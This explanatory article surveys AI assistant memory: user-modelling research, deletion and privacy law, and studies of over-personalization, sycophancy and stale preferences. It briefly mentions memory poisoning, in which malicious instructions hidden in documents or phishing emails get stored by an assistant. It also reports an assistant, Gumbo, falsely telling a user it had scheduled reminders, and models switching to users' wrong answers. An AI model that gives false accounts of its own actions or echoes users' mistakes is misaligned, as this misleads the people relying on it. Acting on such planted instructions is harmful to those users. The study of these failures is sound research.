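Their system takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks, and one model describes the picture in writing. A second model then proposes statements about the user, each with a confidence value. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the statement that the user is invited gets a confidence of 1.0, and the guess that he needs to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4. The system stores each statement with the model's reasoning and the observations behind it, which makes it closer to Kay's um than to ChatGPT's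 list of saved memories.

When a new statement comes in, the system retrieves similar ones and revises them together. In one case it combined two statements, each with confidence 0.6. One was that the user "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", and the other was about sending such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The system concluded with confidence 1.0 that ice cream recipes regularly distracted the user. It keeps statements whose confidence falls to zero, but applications no longer receive them unless they request them.

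The system also lowers a statement's relevance over time, multiplying it by e^(−2 × α × age in days), where the model chooses α for each statement. With α at 0.1, a statement keeps 82 per cent of its relevance after one day and 14 per cent after ten. With α at 0.6, it keeps 30 per cent after one day. A higher α therefore makes a statement fade faster, but the explanation in the text has this backwards and gives the higher value to the fact that someone is a doctoral student, which ought to last for years.

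In a test, 18 people let the system read their last 200 e-mails and then judged 76 per cent of a sample of its statements to be true. Two simpler versions, which could not look up earlier statements, did about as well, at 73 and 74 per cent. But when participants compared the versions directly, they chose the full system in 62 per cent of its comparisons and the simpler versions in 46 and 42 per cent of theirs.

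Shaikh and colleagues also checked the confidence values using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better, and giving every statement a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 for a version that revised its statements without looking up related ones. Every statement with the highest confidence was correct. But giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18, so the individual values added little overall. Most of the error came from underconfidence, which the researchers prefer to overconfidence.

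They then built an assistant, Gumbo, that uses the model to offer help unasked. It applies Horvitz's threshold for offering help, C / (B + C), where B is the benefit of a right offer and C the harm of a wrong one. Gumbo adds M, the harm of staying silent when the user would have wanted the suggestion, which lowers the threshold to C / (B + C + M). The language model estimates these values from what it knows about the user. Too many suggestions still got through, so the researchers limited Gumbo to one a minute.

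Five people used Gumbo for five days, with no suggestions on the first day so that it could learn. The participants judged 79 per cent of its statements to be true, but its Brier score of 0.28 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every statement a probability of 0.5. They rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One woman was delighted with a plan for moving house that took account of her flatmate, budget and date and drew partly on messages that were not in English. About a fifth of the suggestions were sensible but failed in execution. Gumbo told one man that it had scheduled reminders for him, which it could not do.

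All five knew the researchers or someone the researchers knew, and one said he would never have installed the program otherwise, so the results come from people unusually willing to try it. They ran it on models hosted by the research team, which recommends keeping such systems on the user's own computer or private servers.

Before storing an observation, the system also checks whether the user would expect such information to go to an AI model. In the e-mail test, participants still objected to 7 of 180 statements on privacy grounds. Two of these objections came from one person, who was surprised to see friends named. Three came from someone whose user model had treated a phishing e-mail as evidence of his interests. An attacker could deliberately mislead a user model in this way, and Loomba and Leong see the same danger in assistants, which may store a malicious instruction hidden in a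 document or web page.

### What viewing and deleting cover

An assistant may hold the same fact in several places, and deleting one copy leaves the others. To make ChatGPT forget something completely, a user has to remove it from the memory summary and the saved notes, delete every chat (including archived ones) and file that contains it, and disconnect any connected app that contains it. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but deletes nothing. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days.

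Switching memory off does not delete what is stored. ChatGPT keeps past chats and may work out the same facts again if the user turns memory back on. OpenAI says that even with memory off, it may use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. In Claude, pausing memory keeps the entries for later, while resetting it permanently erases them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer a way to chat without adding to memory, but users have to choose it before they start.

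By default, OpenAI may also use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models. Users can turn this off, but deleting a memory will not undo training that has already happened. Loomba and Leong point out that, in practice, the law treats stored memories differently from facts a model has learned in training. Companies can typically search their stored memories, so the usual duties of access, correction and deletion can apply to them. Those duties are harder to apply to facts dispersed through a trained model.

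The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive that Kay cited in 2001. It requires companies to keep personal information accurate and up to date, and gives people the right to have errors corrected. California's consumer privacy law also includes a right to correct. Its definition of personal information expressly includes inferences used to profile a consumer, so the mistaken note about the vegetarian can matter legally even though the woman never said it. A summary page that leaves some things out probably doesn't fully answer a request for all the data a company holds on someone.

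These rules have already affected who gets the features. OpenAI initially kept its April 2025 upgrade out of Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, citing the need for further regulatory reviews, according to *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Memory for More Personalized Conversations*. Google also left those countries out when it launched its import tool, but later brought the tool to Britain, according to its *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

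### The case for memory and the case against

The companies' best argument for memory is that people leave a lot out of their requests. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a photographer asks what to buy so that an underwater flash sets its own exposure. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it knows the user's camera, housing and two flashes, so it names one product and warns that no single trigger is likely to work with both flashes. OpenAI chose this example, but anyone who has explained the same project to a chatbot several times will see the appeal of memory.

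Critics object mainly to the system, rather than the user, deciding what to record. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 memories belonging to 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96 per cent of them without being asked, although OpenAI's announcement of April 2025 had described saved memories as things "you've asked it to remember". About half of the memories contained psychological insights into the user, and 28 per cent contained personal data as European law defines it. That definition covers any information about an identifiable person, so the study presumably counted narrower categories. A respectable 84 per cent of the memories were based directly on what the user had said, but roughly one in six went beyond it.

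Werdmuller (2026), in *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, sees these numbers as a reason not to trust OpenAI with so much knowledge, especially since many people may talk to a chatbot as they would to a colleague or friend. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, criticizes the way companies sell the feature. In 2024 OpenAI promised to save people from repeating information. By April 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was writing about AI systems that "get to know you over your life". Gaertner objects that a friend who knows you also forgets things and checks with you, whereas a log holds the system's interpretation of what you meant. OpenAI's newer memory does revise itself, which partly addresses this objection, but it does so in the background without asking the user.

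Gaertner accepts that not having to explain everything again is a relief for a busy parent, but argues that the help is inseparable from the data collection, because better help gives people reason to reveal more. Shaikh and colleagues saw this in their own trial, where participants who had at first worried about privacy began to offer the system more data, and two of the five wanted to keep it running.

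The companies reply that users are in control, and in principle they are. But few students looked at how Tutor adapted to them, and ChatGPT's deletion procedure takes far more effort. What an assistant stores by default therefore matters more than how many settings it has. Claude leaves out health and religion by default, which protects people who will never open the memory page, though those who would have liked it to remember these details have to repeat themselves sometimes.

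## Experiments on whether remembered preferences improve answers

Memory helps a user only if the assistant answers better with it than without it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) describes one of the few tests in which people judged answers to questions they had actually asked, based on their own stored memories.

Participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts that listed facts about them, their preferences on ten subjects and 100 of their recent questions. They could edit the result, and they added things that had happened to them in the past month. For each question, a program retrieved nine entries from this material, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with the entries and one without. Participants then said which answer they would rather have received. After the researchers had removed careless responses, 821 judgements from 87 people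 remained. The instructions to the models varied in how strongly they encouraged the use of memories:

| Instruction | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: only where memories would clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary: where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive: wherever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

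If the judgements were split about evenly among the instructions, the three-point gaps in the upper two rows could easily be due to chance, but the gap of almost fifteen points in the last row probably is not. The results therefore give no sign that memory improved these answers overall, and they suggest that pushing a model to personalize makes its answers worse.

These results do not show how often memory helps in everyday use, because each participant judged the answers to only 15 of their 100 questions. A language model chose the 15 by comparing each pair of answers and ranking the pairs by how much the memories had changed the substance. Memory presumably made less difference, for better or worse, to the answers to the other 85.

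Participants' judgements were also inconsistent. Ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later and favoured the same answer in 51 (68 per cent). They agreed with their first judgement in 74 per cent of cases where they had called one answer much better and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. Such inconsistency tends to pull the results towards an even split, so it may hide some real preferences.

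With the ordinary instruction, people chose the memory answers more often than the plain ones for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they chose the plain answers 59.5 per cent of the time and the memory answers 30.7 per cent. No weighted average of the three models' figures matches the overall figures in the table, so this breakdown may be unreliable.

The researchers also tested whether automatic judges, which developers often use in place of people, would make the same choices. On the 291 pairs where people had a clear preference, people chose the memory answer 45 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as judge and given the memories, chose it 67 per cent of the time, and a published reward model chose it 81 per cent of the time. A developer who tuned an assistant's memory to score well with such judges would probably make the assistant mention the user's life too often.

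A small model trained on the participants' choices predicted those of new people with 72.8 per cent accuracy, close to the rate at which people agreed with their own strong preferences. The features that counted most in favour of a memory answer were more headings and greater length, followed by whether the memories were relevant to the question and whether they justified what the answer assumed about the person. Some of the apparent preference for personalized answers is therefore a preference for long, well-organized ones, as it was for the reward models in *PRISM-X*.

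### Five days of personalized advice

People may value memory more once they have used an assistant for a while. For *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind randomly assigned paid participants to three versions of a chatbot, and 992 people finished. Each spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days discussing a topic such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. One version had no information about the person, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third received a summary of a long questionnaire.

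Participants rated both personalized versions well above the plain one on how much the chatbot seemed to know them and adapt to them. Over the five days, participants in every group came to see the chatbot as more useful, more competent and closer to them, but personalization had no detectable effect on these ratings. It also did not make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

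After the first day, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people may find a chatbot presumptuous if it seems to know them before they have got to know it. That cannot explain the result in the memory group, whose chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on yet. It did have the instructions for personalizing, so these alone probably put people off.

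Memory did seem to lead people to reveal more about themselves. The number of personal details people revealed per conversation rose by about 0.16 a day with the plain chatbot and 0.25 with the one with memory, although people did not report being more open. The effect is small and this was one of many exploratory comparisons, but it fits Gaertner's worry that useful memory gives people reason to disclose more.

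The researchers set a new topic each day, so one day's conversation may have had little bearing on the next. The experiment included nothing like the photographer's question about equipment in OpenAI's demonstration, so it was a poor test of the situations where memory is most likely to help. People doing continuing work may also want narrower memory. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 20 people who used ChatGPT for software development disagreed about whether personalization helped, but tended to prefer memory limited to a project over memory about themselves.

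### Preferences that do not apply

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) divides over-personalization into three kinds: bringing in irrelevant facts about the user, agreeing with the user even when that makes the answer less accurate, and giving nearly the same answer to different questions. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) adds tests of whether a system mentions private matters in the wrong setting.

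Irrelevant preferences are hard to filter out because they often look relevant. In an example from Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. A program searching the memory for anything about music will find the preference, and a model that follows it will recommend the wrong tracks. The researchers paired everyday requests with stored preferences and asked people and models whether each preference should be ignored, considered alongside other options or allowed to decide the answer. The figures are percentages of correct classifications:

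| | Ignore | Consider | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 |

The models did this badly even though their instructions were to judge whether the memories applied. When a request came with several preferences, people classified the whole set correctly 73 per cent of the time, but no model did so more than 6 per cent of the time. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. GPT-5 did do worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst of all. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the best assistants of December 2026.

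Their remedy resembles the reasoning in Allen's train-station program. The model reasons about how the user would have worded the request if she had wanted the preference to count. For example, a user who wanted to hear drums would probably not have asked for help falling asleep. With this method, four models handled every preference correctly in an average of 24 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent with the best of the simpler prompts.

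Hu and colleagues compared six models with and without memory on 1,700 questions about 20 users, and memory lowered the scores by 26 to 61 per cent. The comparison favours the models without memory, which know nothing about the user and so cannot bring up irrelevant facts. They scored above 99 per cent on questions unrelated to the user's interests. The differences between memory systems are more informative. With GPT-4o-mini, the memory system MemOS answered 78 per cent of questions about past conversations correctly, against 49 per cent for simple text retrieval, but it also led to more over-personalization. Hu and colleagues found a likely cause in the models' attention, the internal weights that set how much each part of the text influences the next word. The models gave the memories more than twice as much weight per word as the user's question.

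Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, measured both the harm and the benefit. They gave 18 models a list of memories and a question and checked whether a memory from an unrelated part of life had distorted the answer, whether the model had deferred to a stored belief, and, in separate cases, whether it had failed to make full use of a memory that would have helped. The figures are failure rates:

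| Model | Irrelevant memory | Deference to a stored belief | Helpful memory not fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates are far higher than those to expect in ordinary conversation, because a search program looked for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and a model failed a harmful case if any of its three answers was bad. When the researchers swapped memories at random between cases, the rate of irrelevant use fell to between a half and a twelfth of its original level. The comparison between models is more reliable, because human judges ranked eight of them in nearly the same order.

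GPT-4o avoided irrelevant memories partly because it tended to neglect all memories, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 used nearly all the helpful ones and still did fairly well at ignoring irrelevant ones. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a cruder remedy, showing the model only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. A strict similarity threshold cut the use of irrelevant memories from 50 per cent to zero, but the model then failed to use helpful memories in 97 per cent of cases.

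### Preferences that the assistant knows but does not use

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) examines whether an assistant that fails to act on a user's preference has forgotten it or has remembered it but ignored it. In the paper's example, a woman mentions a peanut allergy in an email she wants polished, and weeks later her assistant recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. The study tested 16 systems, some of which read the whole history while others relied on a separate memory. It ran two tests on each of 1,000 preferences of 50 invented people. One asked about the preference directly, for example, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The other set a task in which the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it.

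The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole history, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16 per cent, and on 55 per cent when a memory system called Mem0 gave it short extracted facts. Putting the facts in a usable form therefore helped a good deal, even though the model already had access to the full text.

The systems were least likely to act on preferences about health and therapy. An assistant can apply a taste for spicy food directly when it recommends a restaurant, but to apply a pollen allergy when it suggests a picnic spot, it has to infer that an open meadow is a poor choice. An assistant that stores health details may therefore still fail to use them when they matter.

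To find the cause, the researchers examined 722 cases in which Mem0 had stored a preference but the model had not acted on it. They first gave the model the original conversation, which fixed 31 per cent of the failures, so in those cases the search had not found the right text. Stating the preference outright fixed another 53 per cent, where the model had apparently not recognized the preference in the conversation. In the remaining 16 per cent, the model did not follow the preference even when it was stated outright.

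An automatic judge scored each task by deciding whether the answer with memory reflected the preference better than an answer without it. The judge may have failed some good answers because the answer without memory already suited the person. The test also rewards using a preference and never penalizes overusing it, so a system could score well and still annoy the people studied in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

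### Agreeing with the user

Memories record opinions and mistakes as well as tastes. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception about science, medicine or a moral question. They then asked the model a multiple-choice question on the same point. Their measure of sycophancy covers only questions that the model answered correctly with no history, and counts how often it switched to the user's wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

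| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Notes were worse than the whole conversation because they left out the assistant's side. For the moral questions, Mem0 reduced each conversation to one or two short notes, mostly of what the user had said. If a user argues that it is fine to read a partner's messages and the assistant explains why it is not, the note may say only that the user thinks it is fine. When the researchers had the assistant argue back, Mem0's rate barely changed, from 43.7 to 42.1 per cent, but it fell to 6.9 per cent when the user then accepted the correction. Including the assistant's replies when writing the notes also reduced the problem.

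Memory notes also corrected 72 to 87 per cent of the models' wrong moral answers when the user held the right view. The models seem to have treated a stored opinion as evidence, whether or not it was sound.

The conversations were artificial, and the memory systems were commercial add-ons rather than the ones in ChatGPT or Claude, but a study of real users found a similar effect. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of conversations from 38 people and found that memory profiles increased excessive agreement more than other kinds of context did, with a 45 per cent increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable when the added conversations did not come from a real user, so part of the effect may come from giving the model any long conversation history rather than information about the user.

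### When preferences change

An assistant can also keep following a preference that the person no longer holds. ChatGPT's newer memory updates facts that expire, but people seldom announce that their tastes have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can infer such a change from events in the user's life.

A program assigned preferences to 360 invented users and set when events would change them, and language models then wrote six months of conversations to match. One user, who runs a restaurant, likes emotional support in the form of stories and imagery after a break-up in September. By November, after events that include a fire at the restaurant, the program has changed this preference to step-by-step plans. In December, on the eve of a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt", and the model being tested must choose among five replies. The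 correct reply is a plan, and another tells a story that would have suited her in September.

To make the changes realistic, the researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks, participants described something new they planned to do and rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated them again after the event. For 17.5 per cent of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. That share rises to 46 per cent with a threshold of two points and falls to 7 per cent with four. Some ratings would have moved without any event, because people rarely rate things identically twice. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training.

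The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply 52.8 per cent of the time. Ten models did worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing, which was possible because the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. This removed questions where the obvious reply was correct.

The direct evidence that models rely on outdated preferences is weaker than these scores suggest. On average, models correctly answered 25.1 per cent of questions about changed preferences and 27.9 per cent of those about unchanged ones. When they were wrong, they picked the outdated reply 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly. Nearly all the models show both patterns, so chance is unlikely to explain them, but most of the test's difficulty is unrelated to changes in preferences.

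Li and colleagues also gave 200 of the questions to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon:

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Notes the model had written from the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

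Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help, so the models' main difficulty was not finding the right passage. Having the user state the new preference raised the two models' accuracy by 22 and 11 points. But this removed less than a third of either model's errors, and GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after in effect being told the answer. The models may often have chosen the reply that seemed best for the occasion over the one in the user's recorded style. For example, a person preparing for a debate might reasonably welcome several of the five replies.

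The test is fair only if the event reveals the new preference. To check this, Li and colleagues showed three people the earlier preference, the user's side of the conversation about the event and a list of five possible preferences. The majority picked the intended new preference on 86.7 per cent of 60 questions, and on 83.3 per cent of those where the event was the only clue. Given the full history, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 33 per cent on the questions that all three people got right.

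The annotators knew which preference was at issue and did not have to find the event or choose among written replies, so these figures don't measure human performance on the whole test. Nobody took the complete test, because each history is about as long as a 400-page book.

Agreement among annotators also doesn't show that a real person's preferences would have changed. A language model wrote each event to cause the change, whereas more than four-fifths of the real events in the 13-week study caused no change of the size the researchers were looking for. An assistant that learned of a user's new job and immediately switched her from stories to bullet points would usually be wrong. It would do better to ask her first, and the gain from a single sentence suggests that her reply would be useful.

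Memory systems are poorly suited to finding such events because they search for text that resembles the current question, and a conversation about a fire does not resemble a request for encouragement. One standard search method found the conversation about the event for 18.5 per cent of questions, slightly less often than choosing passages at random would have.

### Conclusions that need recalculating

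Assistants also store conclusions drawn from many records, and these can become wrong even if the person's tastes stay the same. Suppose a man defines an important contact as someone he has met at least a certain number of times recently, and his assistant notes that his important contacts are Ana, Ben and Chloé. The note may become wrong if he deletes a meeting from his calendar or changes the definition. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two steps in correcting such a conclusion, noticing that something it depends on has changed and working out the new value. UMT, the shell that recorded which assumptions each conclusion depended on, was built for the same problem.

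If m is the share of changes that a memory misses, r the share of its recalculations that are right, and a the share of missed items that happen to be right anyway, then:

share correct after a change = (1 − m) × r + m × a

If a memory system misses 30 per cent of changes, recalculates correctly for 90 per cent of those it detects and is right by luck on 10 per cent of those it misses, it will be correct after 66 per cent of changes (0.63 + 0.03). If it recalculates correctly for only 15 per cent of the changes it detects, the total falls to about 14 per cent, slightly more than the 10 per cent it would get by luck if it detected none.

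The researchers created a year of e-mails, calendar entries and other records for each of 20 invented people and then changed some of the definitions. A memory system that detected none of these changes answered about 7.5 per cent of the affected items correctly. One that detected nearly every change and used a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to work out the new values got about 6.7 per cent right. None of the four open models in the study recalculated more than a quarter of such items correctly, while exact calculation by a program got at least 91 per cent right.

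Stronger models can do the work if they see all the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right about 50 per cent of the time when it received a selection of the records and about 92 per cent when it received all of them. Reading all the records could mean processing some 44,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to update a single note. A solution that took less computation was to have the model turn the definition into a short program once and run it whenever the records changed. Even Qwen3.5-9B's programs closed most of the gap to exact calculation when definitions changed, although they sometimes returned answers from records that no longer existed.

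Xu and colleagues also tested six existing memory systems. After a record was deleted, these systems correctly answered only 32 to 47 per cent of questions about the affected items, often because they kept giving the old answer. The version of Mem0 they tested never removed or revised an entry. A user of these systems who deletes a calendar entry therefore cannot assume that the assistant will also discard what it inferred from that entry.
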